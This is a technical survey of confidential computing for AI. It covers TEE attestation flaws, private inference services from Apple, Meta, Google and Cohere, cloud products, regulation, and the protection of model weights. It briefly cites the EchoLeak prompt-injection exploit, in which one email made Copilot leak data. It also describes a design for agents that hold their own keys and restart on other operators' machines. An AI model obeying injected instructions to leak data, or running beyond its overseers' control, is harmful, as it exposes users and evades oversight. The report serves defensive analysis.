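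Outsiders could find some flaws earlier in an open design, but they could not easily check that a finished chip matches it. The manufacturer would still certify the keys, so publishing the design offers little protection against a government order. Much of the processor would also remain closed. Caliptra gets its secrets from fuses that the chip maker's circuitry controls, so a mistake like Milan's could still occur outside the open part.

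Using several vendors can reduce the risk or increase it. Suppose AMD's and Intel's TEEs each have a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of each other. If a company splits a model key between two brokers, one on each vendor's TEE, an attacker needs both halves, and the chance that both TEEs fail is 0.25 percent. But if the company runs full copies of the model on both, a failure of either exposes the weights, and the chance of that is 9.75 percent. Splitting the key does not protect the server that joins the halves and runs the model. AMD and Intel are also both American, so one government could pressure both.

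Proof of location is meant to detect the use of stolen keys. A trusted device in the data centre sends the server a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within that time must come from less than 150 km away. This would expose a thief using the key in another country. It would not stop an attacker in the same building or address hidden flaws. It also shows only where the key is, and the model might be running elsewhere.

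The three remedies are therefore useful additions, but none of them removes the need to trust the company that makes the processor.

### Post-quantum signatures

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA sign attestation reports with ECDSA. An attacker with a sufficiently large quantum computer could compute an ECDSA private key from its public key and forge reports. Forging old reports would not help the attacker, since each verifier sends a new nonce. Replacing conventional public-key encryption is more urgent than replacing these signatures. If a key broker uses such encryption to protect a model key, an attacker can record the exchange now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

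The US standards agency NIST published ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in August 2024. Its strongest version needs 4,627 bytes per signature, but AMD's current report format reserves only 512, so AMD would need a new format. Version 1.4 of SPDM, the protocol that GPUs use for attestation, supports ML-DSA, and so does Caliptra 2.0.

Updating existing servers is harder than changing the attestation report. A firmware update could in principle derive an ML-DSA key from AMD's root seed, because the derivation relies on hash functions, which are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. But Milan's boot ROM checks firmware with RSA, which a quantum computer could also break. An attacker could then sign firmware with version number 255 and obtain the root seed, as in BadFuse. A server with such a ROM therefore needs a new processor to be fully protected.

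In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms, so it is not known whether the weaknesses affect attestation.

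## AI services that promise not to read prompts

Most AI companies ask users to trust a privacy policy, which the company can later change. In September 2026, Kerner reported that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Apple, Meta, Google and Cohere have each built a service that is supposed to prevent even the company's staff from reading prompts. The services differ in how much of this protection an outsider can check.

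### A request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone or computer. Apple's announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, requires that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, sees the data, and that no copy remains in logs or debugging records after the system answers.

Suppose a user asks an iPhone to rewrite a letter about a medical problem, and the phone's own model cannot do it well. The request then goes through these steps:

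1. The phone obtains attestation reports from several of Apple's servers. Each report gives the server's public key and the measurements of its software.
2. The phone looks for those measurements in a transparency log, a public, append-only record of software releases. It ignores any server whose software is not in the log.
3. The phone encrypts the letter with a new key. As Apple's announcement explains, it then encrypts that key so that only the servers it has accepted can recover it. The machines that pass the request along cannot read it.
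4. The phone sends the request through a relay run by another company, which removes the phone's IP address. The relay knows who is asking but cannot read the letter, and Apple's server can read the letter but does not know who sent it.
5. The server decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. The server deletes the letter and the answer.

The relay also makes it harder to target one person. An attacker who has broken into a single server would want to steer a particular politician's requests to it, but the machines that assign requests to servers don't have the sender's identity. The attacker would have to break into many servers to have a good chance of catching the politician's requests.

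A user cannot see whether the server deletes anything, so the promise in step 6 depends on step 2, where the phone checks that the server runs a published program. Researchers can check that this program keeps no data.

At first, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers for Private Cloud Compute. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

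The new version defends against several of the TEE attacks described earlier. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which should exclude a server that an attacker has bought and tampered with. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen Intel key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also treats the host's software as part of the TCB and subjects it to the same public inspection as the rest, whereas most confidential computing products are designed on the assumption that the host is hostile.

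Not all of these protections were in place at launch. Apple said it would add them gradually during a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide was due later that year. Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's.

### Meta, Google and Cohere

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarize unread messages or get writing suggestions without giving Meta the messages. According to AI CERTs, it has also handled private chats with Meta's Muse Spark model since 13 May 2026. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a request path much like Apple's. Fastly runs the relay, and Cloudflare keeps the transparency log. The phone connects to a confidential VM on an AMD processor, and that VM passes the request to other confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

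The relay always hides the user's IP address while the system chooses a server. For some features, later messages go straight to that server, which can reveal the address to Meta. Meta relies on random selection and retry limits to stop anyone from steering a user to a particular machine.

Engineers still need some information to keep such a service running. Meta has disabled remote logins and lets a log message leave the confidential VM only if it matches an approved pattern. The patterns are part of the measured image, so Meta cannot loosen them without changing the measurement. During start-up, logs leave unfiltered because the machine has not yet received any user data.

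Google announced Private AI Compute for its Pixel phones in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes front-end servers that run in AMD confidential VMs and models that run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The TPUs have no standard TEE, but Google says its hardened TPU platform offers comparable protection and gives administrators no way to open a shell.

The phone also checks much less than an iPhone does. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the phone encrypts data to a public key built into Google's software. A Google key store uses the matching private key only for servers that another internal system, Borg Prime, has approved. Borg Prime checks the attestation reports, so the phone relies on Google's assessment.

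Anderson and colleagues, auditors from the security company NCC Group, conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole. Google could make Borg Prime approve a server that copies user data elsewhere. They consider this risk unavoidable because Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the chip. A phone that checked attestation reports against a public log would not prevent a leak in the chip, but it would make a change to the front-end software easier to detect.

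Cohere's Model Vault is for companies, and each customer gets a dedicated deployment. Its encrypted tier, which launched on 16 September 2026 and costs nothing extra, combines Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. According to Kerner, every answer comes with an attestation report, and Intel's verifier service holds the expected measurements. Kerner could not establish whether the system checks the machine once at start-up or for every request.

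Among the other large providers, Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference that covers both users' data and model weights, but it describes a design rather than a product. NVIDIA has not said that OpenAI's ChatGPT servers use confidential mode. Microsoft rents out confidential VMs and GPUs on Azure, which customers can use to build private services, but this does not stop Microsoft from reading prompts sent to its own assistants.

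### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

Private Processing has had the most revealing public audit. In February 2025, before the launch, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) reports no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or kept it afterwards, but it lists 28 problems, eight of them rated high severity.

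Several of the serious flaws would have let an insider get around the protection while the attestation report still looked correct:

- The confidential VM loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it. An insider could have used them to load extra code that recorded messages.
- The measurement did not cover the tables that tell an operating system which devices it has. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to the VM's private memory.
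- WhatsApp accepted the patch level that the server's firmware reported and did not compare it with AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have posed as new.
- WhatsApp did not check which of Meta's transparency logs an entry came from. An insider could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored.
- The system did not verify the GPUs' attestation.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed 16 of the problems the audit found before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits sees the problems as mistakes in building the system, not as flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same ones.

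NCC Group audited the same service and reported another 21 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider writes that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the audit and found a strong privacy posture, but warned about critical dependencies.

One of Meta's fixes added a nonce from the phone to each attestation report, but this does not stop the relay and diversion attacks described earlier. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Private Processing among the affected systems.

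| Service | Hardware | Who can inspect the code | What is logged | Outside audits | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX, Google Titan and NVIDIA Blackwell | Anyone, as published binaries; some source code | No user data, according to Apple | Ernst & Young, on the controls over provisioning servers | Google Cloud version launched without all its protections |
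| Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Eligible researchers, as binaries; weights and system prompts stay private | Approved messages, redacted errors, numerical counters | Trail of Bits: 28 findings, 8 of them high; NCC Group: 21 | Relay and diversion attacks; unencrypted links between GPUs |
| Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs | Auditors; the public gets hashes | Redacted debugging messages, anonymous statistics | NCC Group: main findings rated low | Timing might identify users; Google as a whole could bypass the protection |
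| Model Vault | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | Cohere plans to publish the serving code | No customer data, according to Cohere | Possible once the code is public | Unclear how often the system checks a machine |

The audits cover different things, so a service with fewer findings is not necessarily safer. NCC Group's review of Google's service left out the AMD platform and the phone apps, and the auditors relied on Google's statement that error messages never contain private data. Ernst & Young's report, in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), covers the controls on Apple's server provisioning system for the period from May 2025 to April 2026. That review did not include a search for bugs in the software that handles prompts.

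### What logs and published code prove

A transparency log prevents a company from secretly running a special version of its software for one user. If the phone accepts only logged software, any malicious version leaves a permanent public record.

This works only if nobody can alter the log unnoticed. Engineers usually build such a log as a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the phone recomputes the root. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so phones or auditors have to compare the roots they receive.

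Cloudflare keeps Meta's log as a simple list rather than a Merkle tree. It signs each entry, and WhatsApp checks the signature. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare to publish everything it signs. Hess and colleagues listed this among the minor findings.

An entry in the log is a hash, so researchers also need the program. Google's first release published hashes but not the binaries, so outsiders could see that the software had changed but not how. Google planned to later let experts inspect attestation evidence.

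Publishing a binary proves little if nobody examines it, because the log will accept a program that breaks the privacy promise, and phones will connect to it. Examining the software is skilled work that took Trail of Bits 12 engineer-weeks with the source code, and a volunteer with only the binary would need longer. Meta also releases a new base image about once a week, so an audit soon describes software that is no longer running.

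Researchers may also have to wait to inspect new software. Apple promises to publish its software within 90 days of logging it, and Meta can withhold a software image for about as long if it contains security fixes that are still confidential. Malicious software could run for weeks before an outsider could find it. Public logs and binaries therefore deter a company that fears exposure better than they protect the first users of a bad release.

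Apple has done the most to encourage outside inspection. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes a virtual research lab for testing the server software and rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Trail of Bits urged Meta to provide similar tools for running its images on public clouds.

Source code is easier to read than a binary, but a company could publish clean source code and run something else. A reproducible build rules this out because anyone can compile the source and get a bit-for-bit identical binary, and therefore the same hash. It proves only where the binary came from. Reproducible builds are hard to achieve because compilers and packaging tools often insert dates or file paths, or store files in a varying order. Outsiders cannot reproduce Meta's images from public source code, and Hess and colleagues rated this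 a high-severity problem.

### Which model answered

A user who pays for a large model may want proof that the company did not substitute a cheaper one. The serving software can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the attestation evidence. If the weights are public, the user can download them, compute their hash and check that it matches the one in the evidence.

If a model is secret, users can verify from its hash that the weights have not changed, for example during a period of high demand, but they cannot tell what the model is or whether it has a hidden bias. Meta logs hashes of its models and system prompts but shows the contents only to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements, so users have to trust those reviewers.

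The hash also has to cover everything that determines how the software uses the weights. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's method hashed the contents of the files in a model's folder but not the file names. An insider could have renamed the files so that the software loaded a different one as the model, without changing the hash. The serving code needs measuring too, because a program could load the right weights and then send the prompt to another model.

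A signed response connects a particular answer to all this evidence. The confidential VM creates a signing key and puts the public half in its attestation report. For each answer, it computes

signature = Sign(private key, H(prompt ‖ answer ‖ model hash ‖ nonce))

The user can later show the signature to a court or a customer as evidence that this model gave this answer to this prompt. A recording of an encrypted connection does not prove this to anyone else, because the user shares the connection's keys with the server and could have forged the recording. The signature does not show that the answer is correct, and it proves nothing if an attacker has stolen the signing key or can forge attestation reports.

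WhatsApp users can turn on a record of their requests, the answers and the servers' attestation reports. The fields Meta lists for this record include Cloudflare's signature on the software's hash but no signature on the answer. A user can therefore check which software handled a request, but could not prove to someone else that the recorded answer is unedited.

### Data that leaves the protected service

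An assistant often needs information from outside the confidential VM. When a WhatsApp user asks for a football score, for example, the model writes a search query, and the VM sends it unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, removes the user's identity, and shows the user the exact text of each query. But even a short query can reveal a lot about someone, for example if it names a rare disease and a small town. Users can turn web search off.

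This problem grows as assistants do more for their users. *The future of Siri*, an essay on private assistants, argues that even a perfect TEE does not protect data sent to another system. For example, an assistant that books a flight has to give the airline the passenger's name. Homomorphic encryption would not help, because the airline needs to read the name.

Attackers can also trick the assistant into sending data out. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal sensitive data without the user doing anything. A TEE would not have stopped this because the approved program itself sends the data. Meta's defense in Private Processing is that features do not share data with other people. This restriction is easier to maintain for a message summary than for an assistant that uses other companies' services.

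### Detecting abuse without reading prompts

AI companies usually keep some traffic for a time and have software, and sometimes staff, check it for fraud, hacking or attempts to make weapons. A company that cannot read prompts cannot do this. User reports, which encrypted messaging apps rely on, are little help either. The recipient of a threatening message can report it, but when someone asks a model for help with a crime, no other person is there to report the request.

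One compromise is to run a classifier, a model that recognizes harmful content, inside the TEE. Google's service uses safety modules in a protected environment to check each answer against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material. Meta also runs classifiers and hides even the amount of data sent to them so that its staff cannot infer the result.

The classifier can block an answer, but the company does not learn that this happened. The company therefore cannot ban a user who tries a hundred variations of the same request, and nobody can review the classifier's mistakes to improve it. Both services are supposed to delete each request once it is finished, and a classifier that examines one request at a time will miss a hacker who splits an attack into many harmless-looking tasks.

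Anonymous rate limits restrict how much each user can do without revealing who did what. Google's service uses blind RSA signatures. The phone picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the server

b = H(m) · rᵉ mod N

where N and e are the server's public key. After checking that the account has not exceeded its limit, the server signs b with its private exponent d. The result equals H(m)ᵈ · r mod N. The phone divides by r and is left with H(m)ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the server has never seen. It later presents the token with a prompt. The server can verify the signature but cannot match it to the account that requested it.

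A per-account limit stops one account from flooding the service, but it gives the company no information about what the prompts contain, and an attacker with a thousand accounts gets a thousand times the limit. The company can refuse tokens to accounts it suspects, but it has to identify them without reading their prompts.

The anonymity fails if the server uses a different key for each user, because the signature then identifies the user. Trail of Bits found that key changes could have exposed WhatsApp users in this way, and Meta now has Fastly distribute the keys. Timing can also identify a user, because a token used a second after a phone requests it is easy to match to that phone. WhatsApp therefore fetches tokens in advance.

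A narrow attested disclosure would give the company a little information under fixed rules. The program in the TEE could report how many requests the classifier blocked that day, or release a conversation to a safety team if the classifier found a serious threat. These rules would be in the measured code, so users could check what it releases. Meta already uses this technique for web searches, and Google uses it to collect usage statistics protected by differential privacy.

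Releasing statistics reveals little about users, but it does not identify an attacker. Releasing conversations could identify one, but it would also expose innocent people. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, one in a million is seriously harmful, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those. If the classifier also wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000, the service will release about 90 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones every day. Requiring several flags from the same user before a release would reduce the errors, but the service would then have to remember users between requests and have a way to undo the anonymity that the relay and the tokens provide. Releasing any conversation would also break Apple's rule that only the user may see the data.

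Privacy advocates object to building this mechanism at all. A company that can release conversations about weapons could later do the same for other subjects, by choice or under a government's orders. The transparency log would show that the software had changed, but a user who depends on the service might have no good alternative. Advocates also point out that if a company never has the conversations, it cannot lose them in a breach or hand them over to a court. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and they may stop asking if a stranger might read their questions.

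Safety teams reply that the most dangerous users are the most attracted to a service that nobody can monitor. Retained traffic lets these teams connect accounts that belong to the same group, warn intended victims and discover new ways of getting around a model's safeguards. They can also search it again for misuse that a classifier missed the first time. Without it, they might learn of an attack only after it has caused damage.

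How serious this problem is depends on what the model can do. A tool that summarizes WhatsApp messages gives a criminal very little help, so Meta loses little by not reading its traffic. The lack of any investigation is a serious drawback for a model that can break into company networks. Apple now uses Google Cloud for requests that involve complex reasoning and the use of other software, which makes the problem harder than it was for rewriting letters.

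Misuse is easier to investigate when a service is sold to companies. Cohere knows which company uses each Model Vault deployment, and that company can keep records of its own employees' prompts. An investigator could then ask the company for those records without Cohere or the cloud provider seeing the prompts. This works only if the customer is honest, so the service provider has to vet customers before they send their first prompt.

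## Cloud products, regulation and decentralized networks

A company that wants to run its own model in a TEE can rent the hardware from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS). All three advertise confidential computing. Azure and Google rent out the chip makers' TEEs, which are meant to prevent even the cloud company from accessing the data, while AWS mostly asks customers to trust a system that Amazon designed.

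### What the three clouds rent out

Azure's documentation lists one confidential GPU machine, a VM with 40 cores of an AMD Genoa (Zen 4) processor, 320 GiB of memory and a single H100 with 94 GB. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fits on that GPU and leaves about 24 GB for the KV cache, but a model with 400 billion does not fit. Customers cannot resize the machine. NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability* named only two regions at launch, East US 2 and West Europe.

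Google Cloud offers two GPUs for confidential VMs. Its *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* describes an H100 paired with Intel TDX. Customers can rent it only as spot capacity, which Google may take back at short notice, or as "flex-start" capacity, for which they wait until a machine is free. These terms suit a fine-tuning job better than a service that must always be available. Customers can reserve the other GPU, the smaller Blackwell-generation RTX PRO 6000, but it is still in preview. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists 36 zones for the RTX PRO 6000 and three for the H100. Neither machine can join a cluster.

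The CPU's security matters as much as the GPU's. Google's RTX PRO 6000 machines use AMD SEV, an older design that lacks the RMP. Google also offers SEV-SNP, but the documentation lists it only on Milan processors, and a hostile operator can use BadFuse to forge their attestation reports. Of Google's options, TDX is the better choice for a customer who distrusts Google.

AWS also rents out NVIDIA GPUs and protects them with its Nitro System, a hypervisor and a set of special-purpose cards. According to AWS, its staff have no way to access a customer's machine or the data the customer sends to a GPU, and its service terms cover the controls that prevent this access. AWS (2026) cites an independent review by NCC in 2023 and says it has formally verified that a new component isolates virtual machines. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of bugs, but customers still have to trust Amazon that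 a particular server runs the verified code.

Since September 2025, customers have been able to attest ordinary AWS machines, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). The evidence comes from a virtual TPM provided by AWS's own Nitro System (*NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances*), so the attestation can help protect against anyone except Amazon. A speech company that licenses its weights to a bank could use it to check that the bank's administrators have no way into the machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes how to provide such proof to a third party, but the customer has to build and configure a machine that locks administrators out.

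| | Azure | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU protection | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX | AMD SEV, AMD SEV-SNP on Milan, or Intel TDX | Nitro System, with SEV-SNP on some machines |
| GPU | One H100 in confidential mode | One H100, or one RTX PRO 6000 in preview, in confidential mode | NVIDIA GPUs behind Nitro isolation |
| Verifier | Microsoft's service or the customer's own | Google's service, Intel's for some products, or the customer's own | AWS's key service or the customer's own, using evidence from AWS |
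| Main limit | One GPU per machine | H100s in three zones, without reservations | No evidence independent of Amazon |
| Trust beyond the chip makers | Microsoft's virtual TPM and physical security | Google's physical security, and its verifier if the customer uses it | Amazon as a whole |

Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Intel's verifier became generally available in June 2026 for Confidential Space, Google's service for joint data projects. Google also released software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device and decrypts it only inside the TEE. The software relies on attested TLS, so a buyer should ask how it binds the attestation report to the connection, given the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues found.

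Larger confidential machines are on the way. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) presents a preview on Vera Rubin in which the customer's own operating system runs directly on the hardware. This operating system becomes part of the TCB, so the customer has to secure it. The processor takes fresh measurements after the boot firmware has run, which keeps that firmware out of the TCB. Microsoft designed its November demonstration around a 397-billion-parameter model split across the four GPUs of one node, so the demonstration does not test the rack's other 68 GPUs or the links to them.

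In the same month, Google announced the TPU 8tx, its first AI chip system with confidential computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that AMD processors check each TPU's identity before granting it direct access to protected memory, but that Google has not published key security details. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the system as "coming soon". Buck's *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (2026) reports that AWS began renting out Vera Rubin racks on 1 December. Customers who rent a rack have to request its confidential mode separately.

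### Who uses it

The best evidence of adoption comes from named organisations running named workloads. Apple's use of Google Cloud for Private Cloud Compute is the most demanding public case. Lugani and Narjala also quote Vertebrae, which processes sensitive work discussions on Google's confidential GPUs, and Symphony, which sells software to financial institutions. Symphony's vice-president says that moving these customers to a cloud service would have been impossible without confidential computing. Microsoft reports on its confidential computing blog that it moved its own Windows Licensing Service to Azure.

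Google and Microsoft chose these examples, and none includes the number of machines or requests. Some of the other endorsements are only hopes. Sahamati, an Indian open-finance organisation, tells Google that it sees Confidential Space as a "foundational technology", but this doesn't show that Sahamati runs a service on it.

Product launches are even weaker evidence of adoption. *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) lists Cohere, Deepgram, CrowdStrike and Cisco as partners in DataEnclave, a service the storage company introduced in September 2026. These partners supply models, software or hardware for the product, so the list shows that a bank could buy it, but not that any bank has. Surveys that vendors pay for can't show how many companies use the technology if they count pilots and plans as adoption, since a company that tested one virtual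 machine would count the same as Apple. The named cases indicate that confidential AI is in production at some companies, but nobody has published good evidence of how many.

### The argument from regulation

Vendors sell confidential computing to hospitals, banks and governments partly as a way to comply with the law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption as an example, but it doesn't specify whether data must stay encrypted during use. A company could argue that a TEE is now an appropriate measure, particularly where it slows a model by only a few percent.

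Financial rules come closer to an explicit requirement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, and its technical standards require them to have rules for encrypting data in use "where necessary". A firm that cannot encrypt data in use must process it in a separated and protected environment, or take equivalent measures. A TEE fits that wording well, but a carefully isolated ordinary server might too.

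Under the US health department's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, the health-privacy law HIPAA applies to a cloud company that stores patient records for a hospital, even if the company holds only encrypted data and no key. A hospital that moves its model into a TEE therefore still needs a HIPAA contract with the cloud company.

Whether confidential computing can protect data from foreign governments is harder to settle. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. Vendors argue that the provider could hand over only ciphertext if the customer's key broker is in Europe and the data is in plaintext only inside a TEE.

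In its 2021 recommendations on data transfers, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, accepted encryption for storage abroad if the exporter keeps the keys. The board could not envisage any effective technical measure for cases where a cloud company needs unencrypted data to process it and the authorities in its country have excessive powers. It left open the possibility that new technology would change this. A TEE is a candidate because the cloud company's staff and software never have access to the plaintext. But the key goes to a machine abroad, so this is not the arrangement the board accepted.

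Security agencies are also cautious. ANSSI does not consider confidential computing sufficient protection against a hostile administrator. SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether the technology can deliver digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and systems.

The sovereignty objection to confidential computing is that it moves a country's foreign dependence from the cloud company to the chip maker. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, and their keys certify the machines. A European government that checks its servers with Intel's verifier instead of Google's gains independence from Google but not from US law. It could run its own verifier, but would still rely on the chip maker's certificates. Microsoft presents confidential computing as something to use alongside rules on data location and jurisdiction,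 which is a narrower claim than some of the marketing makes.

A TEE should still make routine government requests for data less productive, because the provider has no plaintext to copy. It offers much less protection against a government willing to compel the chip maker to certify a false key or the cloud company to open the server. A ministry worried about such orders needs hardware in a building it controls.

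### An agent that holds its own keys

Decentralized networks replace the known cloud company with operators who connect their own servers and earn cryptocurrency for running other people's programs. These operators may be anonymous. Customers cannot enforce a contract against an operator they cannot identify, so they have to rely on attestation instead.

Phala and NEAR AI serve language models from confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. The user's program checks the machine before sending it an encrypted prompt, as with large companies' private assistants.

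These networks can also host an AI agent that controls its own money. The agent needs a private key for its cryptocurrency wallet, and neither its developer nor the operator should be able to read that key. Phala's open-source dstack software handles this roughly as follows:

1. The developer records a hash of the agent's program in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain where anyone can inspect it.
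2. An operator starts the agent in a confidential VM, which produces an attestation report covering the program.
3. A key service, which runs in a TEE of its own, checks the report and asks the contract whether it allows that hash.
4. The key service derives the agent's key and sends it to the VM in encrypted form.
5. The agent uses the key to sign payments and messages.

The derivation in step 4 has the form

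agent key = KDF(root secret, agent's identifier)

where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If an operator switches the server off, the agent can restart on somebody else's machine, receive the same key and still control its wallet.

The agent's independence depends on who controls the contract. Anyone who can add a hash to it could approve a program that empties the wallet, just as a key broker's administrator can rewrite its release policy. The root secret is an even better target, because whoever obtains it can compute every agent's key.

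### What the interposer attacks did to these networks

The 2025 attacks on the memory bus gave operators a cheap way to forge the attestation reports that some decentralized networks depend on. The security company Hacken warned of serious consequences for any blockchain that uses SGX attestation to decide who may decrypt data, join a committee or receive a secret.

The WireTap team tried its attack on four blockchain networks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received the consensus seed that all its servers share. Van Schaik and colleagues had earlier obtained such a seed through a processor flaw, but Intel could patch that flaw. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks require permission to join as a trusted node.

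TEE.fail extended the threat to Intel TDX and to BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks for Ethereum. A block builder sees transactions before they take effect and chooses their order. A dishonest builder could notice a large pending purchase, buy first and sell at the higher price, which traders call front-running. BuilderNet processes pending transactions inside TDX virtual machines to hide them from its operators. It is one of the few TEE deployments with a public measure of use. The hosting company OpenMetal says the network builds roughly 30 percent of Ethereum blocks.

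TEE.fail demonstrates an attack on a BuilderNet instance using a forged TDX report, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. Comparing the measurements more strictly would not have helped, because an attacker who can choose them can copy those of the genuine BuilderNet image.

Flashbots, one of the companies that run BuilderNet, responded that the researchers had attacked a non-production instance in a laboratory. It said the attacks did not enable front-running on the real network and required no changes, because its threat model already covered them. This defense is reasonable as long as Flashbots and two other known companies, Beaverbuild and Nethermind, run the network, but it would not hold if anyone could join.

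Secret Network said on the day TEE.fail was disclosed that neither data nor funds were at risk and that node operators did not need to act. It called the attack essentially an extension of WireTap to more processors. That description is fair but not reassuring, because WireTap had already exposed the test network's seed.

### When the likely attacker owns the machine

Physical security in a data centre keeps most attackers away from the memory bus, but on an open network an attacker can buy a server, modify it at home and register as an operator. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail team has published schematics of its interposer, so an attacker doesn't have to design one.

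The damage depends on how the network shares its secrets. Suppose each operator independently has a 1 percent chance of being hostile and equipped for the attack. A customer who sends a prompt to one random server runs a 1 percent risk. But if 200 servers hold the same seed, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A network can limit this risk by giving each server only the keys for its own work and changing them often. An agent's owner can limit losses by keeping only a small balance in the agent's wallet.

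Flashbots has proposed a remedy called Data Center Execution Assurance, a protocol that supplements attestation from the chip maker with evidence from the company that runs the data centre. Intel has announced a similar feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement. An anonymous person could still rent a server and join the network if a known company had custody of the hardware, but someone with a server at home could not join. The network would again depend on a company subject to court orders.

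According to TechRadar, selected customers will be able to install Google's TPU 8tx in their own data centres, so it will face the same problem outside blockchains. Google argues that the technology lowers the risk from people with physical access, even in buildings Google does not run. But TEE.fail extracted keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5, the processor generation that hosts the new TPUs. If a model owner sends weights to such a site, the customer guarding the building may have the strongest interest in copying them.

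## Protecting the weights of frontier models

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run and can use the model without its developer's safeguards. The thief could be a rogue administrator at the cloud company, an intruder who controls the host, an employee who can change the serving code, or an intruder inside the serving software. A competitor could also copy the model's behavior through its public interface without access to the weights. Confidential computing affects each of these threats differently.

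### Five routes to a model

The technology works best against a rogue cloud administrator, who cannot get usable weights from either memory or storage if the TEE works.

An attacker may be able to get the decryption key without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the access policy in Amazon's key service and decrypts them. The cloud company could do much the same, because it runs that service. The TEE therefore blocks this route only if the cloud company does not control the key.

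An intruder with full control of the host has the same powers as the administrator, and possibly more skill and patience. A TEE means this intruder needs a second exploit, but attacks such as Mior show that a determined intruder may find one. The GPU adds little protection of its own. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell depend on the CPU's TEE. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

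Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect their own memory and run only signed code, even if the CPU is compromised. But a host might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, if one signed operation copies numbers between buffers and another sends a buffer out as the model's answer, a host that could choose the order and the addresses might send out weights instead. The draft standard suggests two defenses. Firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in a research design called Ascend-CC, or the lab could merge the operations into larger programs and check that these do not leak data, alone or in combination.

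If an employee changes the serving code to copy the weights elsewhere, the key broker won't release the key until the new measurement is approved. If the lab's release system approves every build automatically, the TEE provides no protection against this employee. Someone could also tamper with the build tools so that clean source code produces a malicious program. Reproducible builds let a separate team detect this.

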